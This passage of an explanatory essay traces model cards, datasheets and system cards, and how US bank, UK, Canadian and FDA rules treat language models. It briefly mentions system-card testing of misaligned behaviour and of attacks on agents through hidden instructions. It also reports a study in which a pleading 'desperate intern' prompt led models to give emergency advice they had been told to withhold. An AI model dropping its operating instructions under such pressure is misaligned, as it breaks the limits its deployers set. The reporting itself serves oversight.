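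Mitchell and colleagues filled in a card for a program that detects smiles. They listed intended uses such as adding cartoon smiles to pictures, describing photographs to blind people and finding photographs of people smiling in a collection. They ruled out using the program to detect emotion, because the people who labelled the photographs had judged how faces looked, not what anyone felt. The card gives four error rates by sex and age. When the program reported that an older man was smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups, and it missed more smiles among men overall.

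Someone sorting wedding photographs can use this information. The program will select too many pictures of older men who aren't smiling, which does no harm, but it will also miss some smiling men, so a person should check the rejected pictures. A shop that wants to measure how happy its older customers are can see from the same page that it needs a different tool.

The second card describes a program from Jigsaw, a Google company, that scores online comments for "toxicity", meaning rudeness likely to drive people out of a discussion. Its intended uses include helping human moderators, but not replacing them. The testers put words such as "gay" into template sentences and measured how well the program separated toxic comments from harmless ones. Version 1 did badly with "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", while version 5 treated the terms more evenly. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that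 every new release needs an updated card.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" says that a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty, and that standardisation is unlikely to be strict enough to prevent misleading cards in the near term.

### Questions about a dataset

Gebru and colleagues circulated the first draft of their proposal for datasheets in March 2018. They took the idea from electronics, where even a simple component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics and test results. Their questions for dataset creators fall into seven groups that follow the life of a dataset: motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. Under the proposal, creators should explain, for example, whether the people in the data knew it was being collected, whether they consented, and whether they could later withdraw consent.

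Dataset creators were supposed to read the questions before collecting any data, so that they could still change their plans. For the same reason, Gebru and colleagues opposed generating datasheets automatically. They also tried the questions on product teams at two large technology companies and found that the teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical ones when these had their own section. They therefore spread these questions through the other sections.

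"Datasheets for Datasets" already noted that scraped data would be difficult to document, since whoever gathers it cannot ask the writers for details such as age and sex. It also acknowledged that no creator can foresee every use of a dataset.

### Filling in the card for a general-purpose model

Mitchell and colleagues let developers define the intended use as broadly as they liked, so "working with text" would be a valid entry for a language model. But that entry would be useless, because it is too broad to help developers choose which groups and errors to evaluate. In practice, developers publish a usage policy that mostly lists what customers must not do and leaves other uses open.

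Mitchell and colleagues ruled out emotion detection in the smile detector's card because the program would get it wrong. A usage policy instead mostly forbids things the model might do well, such as helping someone make a weapon. Those bans are sensible, but an honest customer can't learn from them where the model is likely to make mistakes.

A general-purpose model has no single list of relevant groups either, because the groups depend on the task. Dialect matters if the model marks essays, an applicant's name matters if it ranks CVs, and the user's age matters if it runs a chatbot like My AI. A developer could list the groups only after choosing a task.

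A smile detector gives yes-or-no answers, so a few standard error rates describe it well. For a general-purpose model, developers report scores on many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Like the error rates on older model cards, each score is a measured result on a stated task. But the benchmarks' makers choose the tasks, and few businesses need a model that can do some of them, such as solving mathematics olympiad problems.

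Benchmark scores also typically count a single try at each question, or any success in several, which hides inconsistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions were grouped into families of four closely related ones. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the related questions.

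Repetition alone explains part of this drop. If a model is right 97 percent of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will be right four times in a row only 89 percent of the time (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.885). The test is also harder than ordinary work would be, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. Images accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, so an office that uses a model only on typed letters might see fewer failures. But the office gets similar letters every day and needs the model to handle all of them, so the lower figure is the more relevant kind. The 2018 card had a place for such figures, since Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to report how much results varied.

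### Describing a large part of the web

The smile detector's card names the public collection of celebrity photographs its developers used. The toxicity card calls its training data proprietary and only outlines it, so developers were already keeping data secret before general-purpose models arrived.

A developer can describe billions of web pages by source, though not one at a time. In 2022 the research group EleutherAI published a datasheet for the Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources that it had assembled for training language models. Many of the original datasheet questions also have short answers for scraped data. For example, when asked whether the people in the data knew it was being collected, a developer could answer that most did not.

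Developers' reluctance explains much of the missing documentation of training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable models with downloadable weights came with the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Yet the same report describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model's data and training code along with the weights. Gebru and colleagues had warned that a datasheet might expose its author to legal risk, and that risk has become very large. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over its use of pirated books.

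### From one page to 319

Leading developers now publish "system cards", which cover the safeguards around a model as well as the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated 9 June, runs to 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong. Fable and Mythos are one model with two levels of safeguards. The differences from the smile detector's card are not only in length:

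| | Smile detector, 2018 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 page | 319 pages |
| Intended use | A few kinds of photo application | General use, within a usage policy |
| Main subjects | Errors in detecting smiles | Dangerous abilities, misuse, user wellbeing, bias, attacks on agents, general ability |
| Main comparison in the summary | Between groups of people | With earlier Claude models |

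The system card reports far more testing than any early card, including some unflattering results. Anthropic reported that the new model had become worse in some ways at responding to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It also cited outside testing by METR. The order of subjects has stayed much the same since. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the November card starts with a summary of the training, then covers dangerous abilities, cybersecurity, safeguards and the safety of agents.

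Anthropic also corrects its cards. Two days after publishing the June card, it fixed several mistakes, including one about a test in which the model runs a simulated vending business. Fable 5 had done best at "high" effort, not at "max" as the card had stated. The correction is small, but it means that even one model's score on one test depends on a setting the customer chooses.

The link between a use and an error is harder to find. According to the June summary, the model performs about as well as its predecessors on bias, but the summary does not specify who gets worse results or in what kind of work. The body of such a card has much more detail. But even in 319 pages, a developer cannot give the error rate for summarising heating benefit claims in a particular Canadian department, because the developer has never seen the claims.

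### What developers wrote when cards were optional

The largest study of model cards describes the period just before ChatGPT. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined all 74,970 models that were on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, on 1 October 2022. Of these, 32,111 had a card, or 42.8 percent, and they accounted for 90.5 percent of downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect which sections each card contained:

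| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Even these figures are generous, because Liang and colleagues counted any model with a README file, the usual introductory note to a piece of software. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) explains that Hugging Face labels that file "Model Card" whatever it contains. The average card had 191 words.

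Developers who reported results tended to give one figure for a whole test rather than separate figures for different groups. Many of these models were specialised ones with an obvious use, such as writing tweets about Indian politics, so their developers cannot have left out group results because the models were general-purpose. Writing a card was not especially slow either, since one of the study's researchers added detailed cards to 42 popular models at about 40 minutes each. But that would not have been enough time to run new tests on separate groups, which take the most work.

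The researchers added those 42 cards to test whether better documentation attracts users. In one batch of 16 models, weekly downloads rose by 29 percent, while similar models they had left alone showed no significant change. The other batch, of 26, did no better than the comparison group, perhaps because of the Thanksgiving holiday. A rise in downloads would show that people like documented models, but not that the cards prevented misuse.

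*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a smaller and more recent study, found fuller cards. Of the 100 Hugging Face cards it examined, over 90 percent included evaluation metrics and about 60 percent mentioned out-of-scope uses. The two studies chose and assessed their cards differently, so they don't establish a trend.

### Leading companies and the Transparency Index

The fullest evidence on what the companies behind the best-known models disclose comes from the annual Foundation Model Transparency Index. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items, ranging from the sources of training data to policies on legal action against outside testers. The average score was 40.7, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

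The scores before and after the fall are not directly comparable. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team added new items and raised the standard for several others. The list of companies also changed. But some companies plainly became more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not. The edition is also a year old. The models it covers, listed in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), include Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, which both have newer successors.

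Companies disclosed least about their training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models. They were more open about tests of abilities and risks, but often gave too little detail for others to repeat the tests. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. Without that information, a reader cannot know whether a high score reflects ability or memorized answers. The smile detector's developers avoided this problem by setting aside some photographs for testing.

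Some companies have published their cards late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published its card six weeks later. Customers were therefore choosing whether to use these models before any card was available. Because the cards are voluntary, each company decided which releases needed one and when to publish it.

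### The EU's Model Documentation Form

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to document them, with lighter duties for some open-source models. A code of practice, written by independent experts for the European Commission and published in July 2025, includes a Model Documentation Form for this purpose. Signing the code is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must meet the legal duty another way.

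The form covers the model's architecture and size, its distribution and licence, its intended and prohibited uses, how the provider trained it and on what data, and how much computing power and energy this took. It marks each item for one or more of three readers: the Commission's AI Office, national authorities, and "downstream providers", meaning companies that build the model into their own systems. Authorities must request their part and have a reason connected with their duties. The code encourages providers to consider publishing the information but does not require publication.

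This gives developers a firm reason to keep records, which the voluntary practice never did. It also brings back the heading "intended uses", but the provider only has to describe the uses. The form has no section for errors measured against those uses or for results by group. Providers of the most powerful models report their tests for severe risks separately to the AI Office. The recruiter who ranks CVs with an ordinary chatbot would get nothing from the form, because an employer that only uses a finished product is not a downstream provider.

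Every provider must also publish a summary of its training content. The Commission's template for this summary includes a list of the web domains the provider scraped most, covering the top 10 percent by volume, or fewer for small companies. The result is a datasheet organized by source, like EleutherAI's, but with far fewer questions.

Wan and colleagues found that the code's signatories scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. It is too early to credit the code with making them more open, since companies that were already more open may have been readier to sign.

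### Success or loss

One can see the system card as the model card's greatest success. In 2018 developers published models with almost no documentation, and now a leading laboratory publishes hundreds of pages, including unfavorable findings about its own product. Mitchell and colleagues wanted model card authors to consider risks to health and safety and to name especially fraught uses. System cards have expanded those parts enormously because a model that can find security flaws in software can also harm people when it works correctly, whereas a smile detector could harm them mainly through its errors.

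The less flattering view is that developers kept the name and dropped the central idea, which was to state a use and then measure whom the errors harm. A reader of the smile detector's card could decide whether to use the program. A system card is better suited to judging whether the developer should have released the model, which matters more to regulators and the public than to a customer choosing a product. Even the people who grade companies on transparency no longer seem to look for such measurements, since none of the index's 100 items is specifically about results for different groups of people.

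The second view is more accurate about what deployers lost, but it puts the loss too late. Liang and colleagues' figures show that most developers never adopted the central idea, even for models with one clear use. General-purpose models then made it hard to adopt, because they had no single use to measure.

Developers that run their own chatbots can see what people use them for, so they could still publish error rates for the twenty most common uses, separated by language or by the sort of name in the document. The toxicity test, which swaps words in template sentences, would work for CVs almost unchanged.

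Model cards were *rewritten* by the developers themselves because no other body was in charge of them. Datasheets could have *held by reinterpretation*, since EleutherAI showed that their questions can apply to data sources instead of single items, but most leading developers don't publish the answers.

### What a deployer can learn

A company choosing a model can still learn a lot from a system card, including which requests the developer tries to block, how well the model resists hidden instructions in a web page or email, and whether it has become worse at anything since the last version. Benchmark scores help the company make a shortlist, but a score of 97 percent doesn't guarantee similar results on its own work.

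A buyer cannot learn from a model card how often the model will be wrong on the buyer's own documents, or for which of its customers. It also cannot assume that every result applies to the product it is buying. Anthropic's summary in the September card gives the results of its standard safety tests for Mythos 5.1, which only vetted customers can use directly. Everyone else gets Fable 5.1, which has additional safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

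For example, Anthropic wrote that it had largely dealt with the problem in the June finding on suicide and self-harm by changing the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat service. A system prompt is the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. A school that builds a homework helper on the same model writes its own system prompt, so its helper may not have the fix.

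The school could find out by writing a hundred messages like those pupils might send, running each several times, and counting the bad replies separately for younger pupils and for those writing in a second language. Few schools have the staff for this, and if each did it, they would mostly repeat one another's work. The developer could run such a test once and publish the result for all of them.

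## US bank guidance on model risk

Large US banks have the staff to test a language model they rent, because their supervisors have expected them since 2011 to test the models they use, including those they buy. That year, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance usually known by the Federal Reserve's reference number, SR 11-7. The third federal bank supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), adopted it in 2017.

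Such guidance does not bind banks as a law does, but the agencies wrote of "supervisory expectations". According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), this wording left it unclear how supervisors would treat a bank that departed from the guidance.

### Three checks on a number

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". The inputs can be an expert's opinions, as long as the output is a number. The agencies worried that a model might be wrong, or that a bank might use a sound model for a purpose it did not suit.

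Banks were to check each model in three ways:

- *Conceptual soundness*: is there good evidence for the design and the choice of variables, and do the data resemble the bank's own customers?
- *Ongoing monitoring*: does the model still work as products, customers and markets change, and has anyone altered its code without approval?
- *Outcomes analysis*: how do the model's estimates compare with what later happened?

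The guidance assigned most of this work to people who had not built the model and had no stake in its approval. These reviewers needed the expertise to find faults and enough standing in the bank to get them fixed. The agencies called this kind of review "effective challenge".

Suppose a bank's model predicts that 2 percent of 10,000 new loans will default within a year, and 3 percent do. The bank expected 200 defaults and got 300. If each loan defaults independently of the others, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14, so chance alone would keep the total between about 173 and 227 in nineteen years out of twenty. Three hundred is far outside that range. (Defaults tend to come together in a recession, so a careful bank would allow a wider one. With only 100 loans, three defaults instead of two would mean nothing.)

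The bank then looks for the cause. If the extra defaults are spread evenly across borrowers, the bank can raise every estimate by half. If most are among restaurant owners, the model probably lacks a variable and the bank has to rebuild it. Under the 2011 guidance, independent staff review the correction, and the bank compares the old and new versions with real outcomes before switching.

### A language model that answers complaints

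Suppose the same bank rents a language model to draft replies to complaints. A customer writes that the bank charged a $35 overdraft fee twice. The model drafts an apology and promises a refund within three days, although the bank's refunds take ten days. A clerk reads the draft and sends it.

The draft reply is not an estimate, and nothing that happens later will show what the right reply would have been. If the customer doesn't write again, the letter may have settled the matter, or the customer may have given up.

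The bank cannot review the design either, because the supplier does not share the weights or training data. The agencies anticipated a similar problem in their 2011 guidance, which says a bank should ask the vendor for evidence of how it developed the product, its test results and its known limitations. If the bank cannot see the code, it should rely more on comparisons with other models and on sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs slightly and checking whether the output changes more than it should. The bank can do some of this with the complaints assistant by rewording a complaint or changing the customer's name. But the developer's system card has no results for overdraft complaints, and the training data, which comes from a large part of the public web, is not a sample of the bank's customers.

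Monitoring is also difficult when a bank rents a model. The agencies expected a bank to control and log every change to a model's code, and to review each model at least once a year. But the supplier of a rented model makes the changes, and may make several between annual reviews. The bank can avoid this by using a fixed, dated version, but only until the supplier withdraws it.

The bank could still measure an error rate itself. Its reviewers might read 400 drafts and mark any with a wrong amount, date or promise. If they find 12, the error rate is 3 percent, give or take about 1.7 points, and the bank can compare it with a limit it set beforehand. This would have fit the spirit of the 2011 guidance, which allows expert judgment in outcomes analysis. Under the same guidance, banks that lack the usual tests should limit a model's use and inform senior managers of its weaknesses.

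A bank can partly replace outcomes analysis by having reviewers check the model's output for errors, but this is weaker because it depends on their opinion of what counts as an error, whereas a loan default is a fact. The bank also cannot recalibrate a model that belongs to someone else, though it can rewrite its instructions to the model, add checks or stop using it for some complaints.

### Stretching the 2011 text

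Before 2026, banks could not get a clear answer on whether a language-model assistant that writes letters counted as a model under the guidance. On the more natural reading, it falls outside the definition because the bank uses only the letter, which is not a quantitative estimate. There is also a technical argument that it is a model, since it calculates a probability for each possible next token, though the bank never looks at those probabilities.

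Supervisors had two ways to cover language models that did not meet the guidance's definition of a model. A footnote to the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, called for "a rigorous control process" for more qualitative approaches that did not count as models. In 2021 the OCC added to its handbook for examiners that a bank should manage an AI system according to the risk of the function it supports, even if the system did not meet the definition. With no rules written for generative AI, SR 11-7 became the main framework for it in US banks.

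The guidance was a poor fit for models that changed continuously, which some validation teams put on a fixed annual cycle. Rob Nichols, the president of the American Bankers Association, later complained that the old guidance had "created a great deal of regulatory uncertainty". Smaller banks also found the annual cycle a burden for ordinary models. In October the OCC (2025) clarified that community banks did not have to validate every model every year, and promised not to criticise a bank solely for how often or how thoroughly it validated its models, if its choice was reasonable. It called this a first step in a broader review.

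### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Its definition of a model covers only "complex" quantitative methods, which excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and most software that follows fixed rules. The guidance keeps the three checks, but mostly describes them as "sound practice". Sullivan & Cromwell note that the agencies dropped the annual review, most of the specific duties of boards, and the explicit call for a contingency plan in case a vendor's model becomes unavailable.

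The agencies also wrote that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act against a bank that breaks the law or manages model risk poorly enough to be unsafe.

Generative AI appears only in footnote 3, where the agencies described generative and agentic AI models as "novel and rapidly evolving" and therefore "not within the scope of this guidance". Other kinds of AI remain covered. For anything the document leaves out, they wrote, the way a bank already manages its risks "should guide the determination of appropriate governance and controls". The 2011 footnote on qualitative approaches called for rigorous control, whereas the new one leaves each bank to decide what is appropriate.

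The verdict on the US guidance is *excluded the models*. For the complaints assistant, the exclusion mostly confirms what the old definition implied. It matters more when a language model produces a number. Suppose a bank replaces its old default model with a generative one that takes each borrower's file and estimates the probability of default. The bank can still do outcomes analysis by comparing those estimates with actual defaults. SR 11-7 would have covered the new model, but on the wording of footnote 3, SR 26-2 does not, even though the task is the same.

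### Restraint or a gap

Some commentators consider the exclusion prudent. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the technology is changing too quickly for any fixed framework, and that banks' existing obligations still apply. For instance, a lender that uses a language model must still tell applicants why it refused them credit. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, makes a similar case in *SR 11-7 Just Wrote Itself Out of the GenAI Conversation* (2026), which describes the exclusion as a chance for banks to influence what comes next.

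Others see a gap in the guidance. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers now have to work out the hardest questions, especially about agents, by themselves. It cites a finding that US lawsuits related to generative AI rose by 978 percent between 2021 and 2025. This is weak evidence about banks, because it covers every industry and starts the year before ChatGPT appeared. According to Pape (2026) in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, state attorneys general agree that there is a gap and want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies.

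Annual validation plainly did not suit models that change every few weeks, which supports the case for restraint. But the agencies had just removed the annual review, along with most of the other detail that rapid change would make obsolete. The remaining advice is to state a model's purpose, test it before use, understand its limits and keep monitoring it. That advice is about as useful for a language model as for a credit-scoring model. Generative AI was also not very novel by then, more than three years after ChatGPT's launch.

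Footnote 3's exclusion of language models explains less of the gap than its critics suggest. Even if the agencies had included these models, a bank could have ignored the guidance on them without drawing criticism for that alone. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to scrap their recent limits on supervisory criticism because they could obstruct oversight of AI risks. Scrapping the limits would probably strengthen supervision more than deleting the footnote would.

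In April, the agencies promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. Such a request asks banks and the public for evidence and opinions, and creates no duties. DefenseStorm (2026), a security firm that serves banks, reported that the agencies had not issued the request by mid-June. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described it as planned on 9 July.

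### What examiners ask instead

Despite the exclusion, supervisors still asked about language models. By June they were raising AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Wilkes, 2026) reported that three leading US regulators wanted to know whether banks used Chinese technology, whether they used agents in cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems.

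Examiners also have new instructions. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes the questions, document requests and risk tiers for examining AI that the state agencies' umbrella group published in September. State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks. On 4 November the OCC published a framework for its own examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which concerns the AI that banks already use. The title is the term the OCC adopted for AI after an executive order that autumn.

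The OCC intends the framework mainly for the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. A system's risk depends on what could happen if it fails, how much power to act the bank has given it, and how closely people supervise it. For example, a simple rule-following agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts (OCC, 2026). The complaints assistant would rank fairly low while a clerk reads every letter, and higher if the bank let it issue refunds itself, regardless of whether its output is a number.

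Under the framework described in Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may record what a system is for, who may use it, what data it can reach and what it is allowed to do, both before launch and after any material change. Some principles of model risk management still apply, but a bank can adapt its testing to models that give different answers to the same question or that a supplier keeps updating. Those two features made SR 11-7 hard to apply to the complaints assistant.

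The framework is still much weaker than a rule. It guides examiners and, as Morrison Foerster emphasise, sets no expectations for banks. It also comes from only one of the three agencies. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026) argues that examiners already have some of the tools they need. That is plausible where examiners look closely at a bank, but a bank deciding in advance how much testing is enough has little guidance.

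### The UK and Canada

Supervisors in Britain and Canada kept language models inside their guidance on model risk. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority issued supervisory statement SS1/23 in May 2023, which took effect a year later for banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Much of its definition of a model matches the one in SR 11-7, but it also allows qualitative output, so a drafted letter can qualify.

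Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025. The guideline covers insurers as well as banks. Its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine-learning methods, and refers to a model's "results" without requiring them to be numbers.

| Guidance | In force | What a model produces | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
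| SR 11-7 (US) | 2011 to April 2026 | Quantitative estimates | Not mentioned |
| SR 26-2 (US) | Since April 2026 | Quantitative estimates | Excluded |
| SS1/23 (UK) | Since May 2024 | Quantitative or qualitative output | Covered if it meets the definition |
| E-23 (Canada) | From May 2027 | Results | Covered as an AI method |

The British and Canadian wording shows that changing the definition was enough to bring generative AI in. The UK made that change three years before the US agencies issued SR 26-2, which weakens the argument that supervisors had to leave generative AI out because it was too new.

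A wider definition of a model does not make the checks easier. From May 2027, a Canadian bank that uses one complaints assistant in Toronto and New York will have to manage it as a model in Canada, and its validators will have to decide what to compare the assistant's letters with. They may well count errors in a sample of drafts, which the New York office could already do without guidance requiring it.

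## US medical device rules and intended use

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, looks first at what a product is for, whereas the US bank agencies defined a model by what it produces. Under federal law, a device is a product that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. An exercise bike is a device if the company sells it for rebuilding muscle after surgery, but not if the company sells it for keeping fit.

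In device law, a product's intended use determines whether a company needs the FDA's permission to sell it and what the company must prove to get that permission, whereas the intended use on a model card has no legal effect. Most moderate-risk devices need a clearance, which requires the maker to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Riskier devices generally need more evidence.

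A disclaimer does not settle a product's intended use, because an FDA regulation lets officials infer the company's intention from its claims, the product's design and the circumstances of its sale. Those circumstances can include the company's knowledge that people use the product for something it does not advertise. (The regulation has specified since 2021 that knowing doctors use an authorised device for another purpose does not by itself show that the maker intends that purpose.) In July 2025, for example, the FDA warned WHOOP, which makes fitness bands, that its blood pressure feature was an unauthorised device. WHOOP called it a wellness feature, but the FDA replied that estimating blood pressure is inherently tied to diagnosing high or low blood pressure.

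### The exemption for advice to doctors

In December 2016 Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition of a device, including administrative tools, patient records and programs that encourage a healthy lifestyle. It also removed some "clinical decision support", meaning software that helps with decisions about a patient's care. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

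1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns from sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations, and so not to rely primarily on them.

Small differences can decide whether software is a device. One blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but a series of readings from a continuous monitor is a pattern, so software that analyses the series is a device. Under the third condition, software that advises patients or their carers is not exempt. A program that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor may therefore be exempt, but it is a device if it suggests the same diagnosis to the patient.

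A language model that reads a patient's notes and lists possible treatments can meet the first three conditions without much difficulty, but the fourth is harder. The FDA recommends that the maker describe how it developed the software, what data it relied on and how the software performed in clinical studies, so that a doctor can judge whether the results apply to the patient. A program that applies a published guideline can cite the guideline as the basis for its answer. A language model can also cite a guideline, but the citation may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Its maker also cannot easily show that the training data represent the doctor's patients.

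The FDA allows other ways of meeting the fourth condition, and a doctor who checks a recommendation against the cited guideline has arguably reviewed a basis for it. But the FDA does not accept that software for urgent decisions meets the condition, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to check. Two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), connect this to automation bias in their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, and it grows when people are in a hurry.

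In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance. It still reads the third condition as requiring a choice of options, so software that recommends only one treatment falls outside the exemption. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules. A program that recommends one antibiotic from symptoms and past prescriptions can now reach doctors without review. So can one that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from facts such as blood pressure and smoking, but not one that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours.

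Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner at the time, presented the revision as a way to promote innovation in AI. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the FDA issued it without asking for public comment, which was unusual for changes of this size.

### Changes agreed in advance

Before general-purpose models arrived, the FDA saw that one of the five assumptions, that a product has a stable version, was failing. In April 2019 it published a discussion paper on medical software that learns. Most of the AI devices it had authorised by then were "locked", meaning that the same input always gave the same result. A maker that wanted to retrain its software on new scans might need a new clearance each time, which would discourage most makers from improving their products.

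The paper proposed that a maker describe in advance which changes it expected to make and how it would test each one. The FDA would review this plan together with the device, and the maker could then make the listed changes without seeking another review. Congress put the idea into law in December 2022, and in December 2024 the FDA issued final guidance on these "predetermined change control plans" for AI. By 2025, about a tenth of new clearances for AI devices included one, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA Approved AI Medical Devices List*.

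This is one of the more successful ideas from the period, but it assumes that the maker controls the changes to the device. A firm that builds a device on a rented language model controls only the changes to its own software.

### A chatbot that gives a device's answer

A doctor can also ask a general chatbot what to do, even though no maker has presented it as decision support. *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) reports a test of GPT-4 and Llama-3 on simulated preventive care and emergency cases. The researchers told both models to stay within the FDA's conditions for exempt software. One version of the instructions described the conditions, and another added examples from the FDA's guidance. They checked whether the answers met the conditions or amounted to the kind of advice that only an authorised device should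 give.

On preventive care, both models' answers met the conditions. In emergencies, with the shorter instructions, all of GPT-4's answers and 52 percent of Llama-3's were device-like. The researchers also tried a prompt in which a "desperate intern" pleads for direct help, and both models gave device-like advice. The recommendations were clinically appropriate. Some were suitable for a bystander, such as giving naloxone for an opioid overdose, while others, such as intravenous antibiotics, required a trained clinician.

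The figure for emergencies partly reflects the FDA's definition. Since decision support for urgent cases is always a device function, the only compliant answer to a question about an overdose is a vague one, even though advice to give naloxone would help an unconscious patient more. Both models are also several generations old. The study is better evidence on the narrower question of whether a maker can keep a general-purpose model inside the exemption by instructing it. Instructions did not keep these two models inside it.

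The result does not make either model a medical device, because that depends on the maker's intended use, and neither OpenAI nor Meta sold its model for emergency medicine. A regulated product and an unregulated one can therefore give a doctor the same sentence about the same patient, even though only the regulated one has clinical evidence behind it.

Makers' disclaimers have meanwhile become rarer in their models' answers. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) measured how often language models, when given 500 medical questions, warned that they were not doctors or could not give medical advice. The share of answers with such a warning fell from 26.3 percent for models from 2022 to 0.97 percent for those from 2025. A company may keep the disclaimer in its terms of use, but few people read those before asking a medical question.

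### An insulin app with a language model

By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component. A government spokesperson told the trade publication MedTech Dive that none was a generative AI device. In June, the diabetes care company UpDoc had announced that the FDA had cleared its app, which UpDoc called the first cleared medical software to use "patient-facing large language models".

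The way the app works makes the two statements easier to reconcile. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a prescription product for adults with type 2 diabetes. A doctor enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient reports glucose readings, meals and symptoms by voice or text, and the app uses the doctor's rule to calculate the dose. The FDA compared the product with an older insulin calculator and cleared it as a drug-dose calculator. UpDoc submitted software tests and studies of whether patients and doctors could use the app safely, but no clinical study.

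Suppose the doctor's rule is to add two units of insulin if the average of three morning readings is above 130. A patient reports 115, 125 and 121, which average about 120, so the dose should stay the same. If the conversational part of the app takes "one fifteen" as "one fifty", the average becomes 132 and the app adds two units the patient doesn't need, even though its calculation is correct. This is why the consultancy Innolitics, in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), says the main risk of such a design is that the language model extracts the wrong facts, not that it invents a dose.

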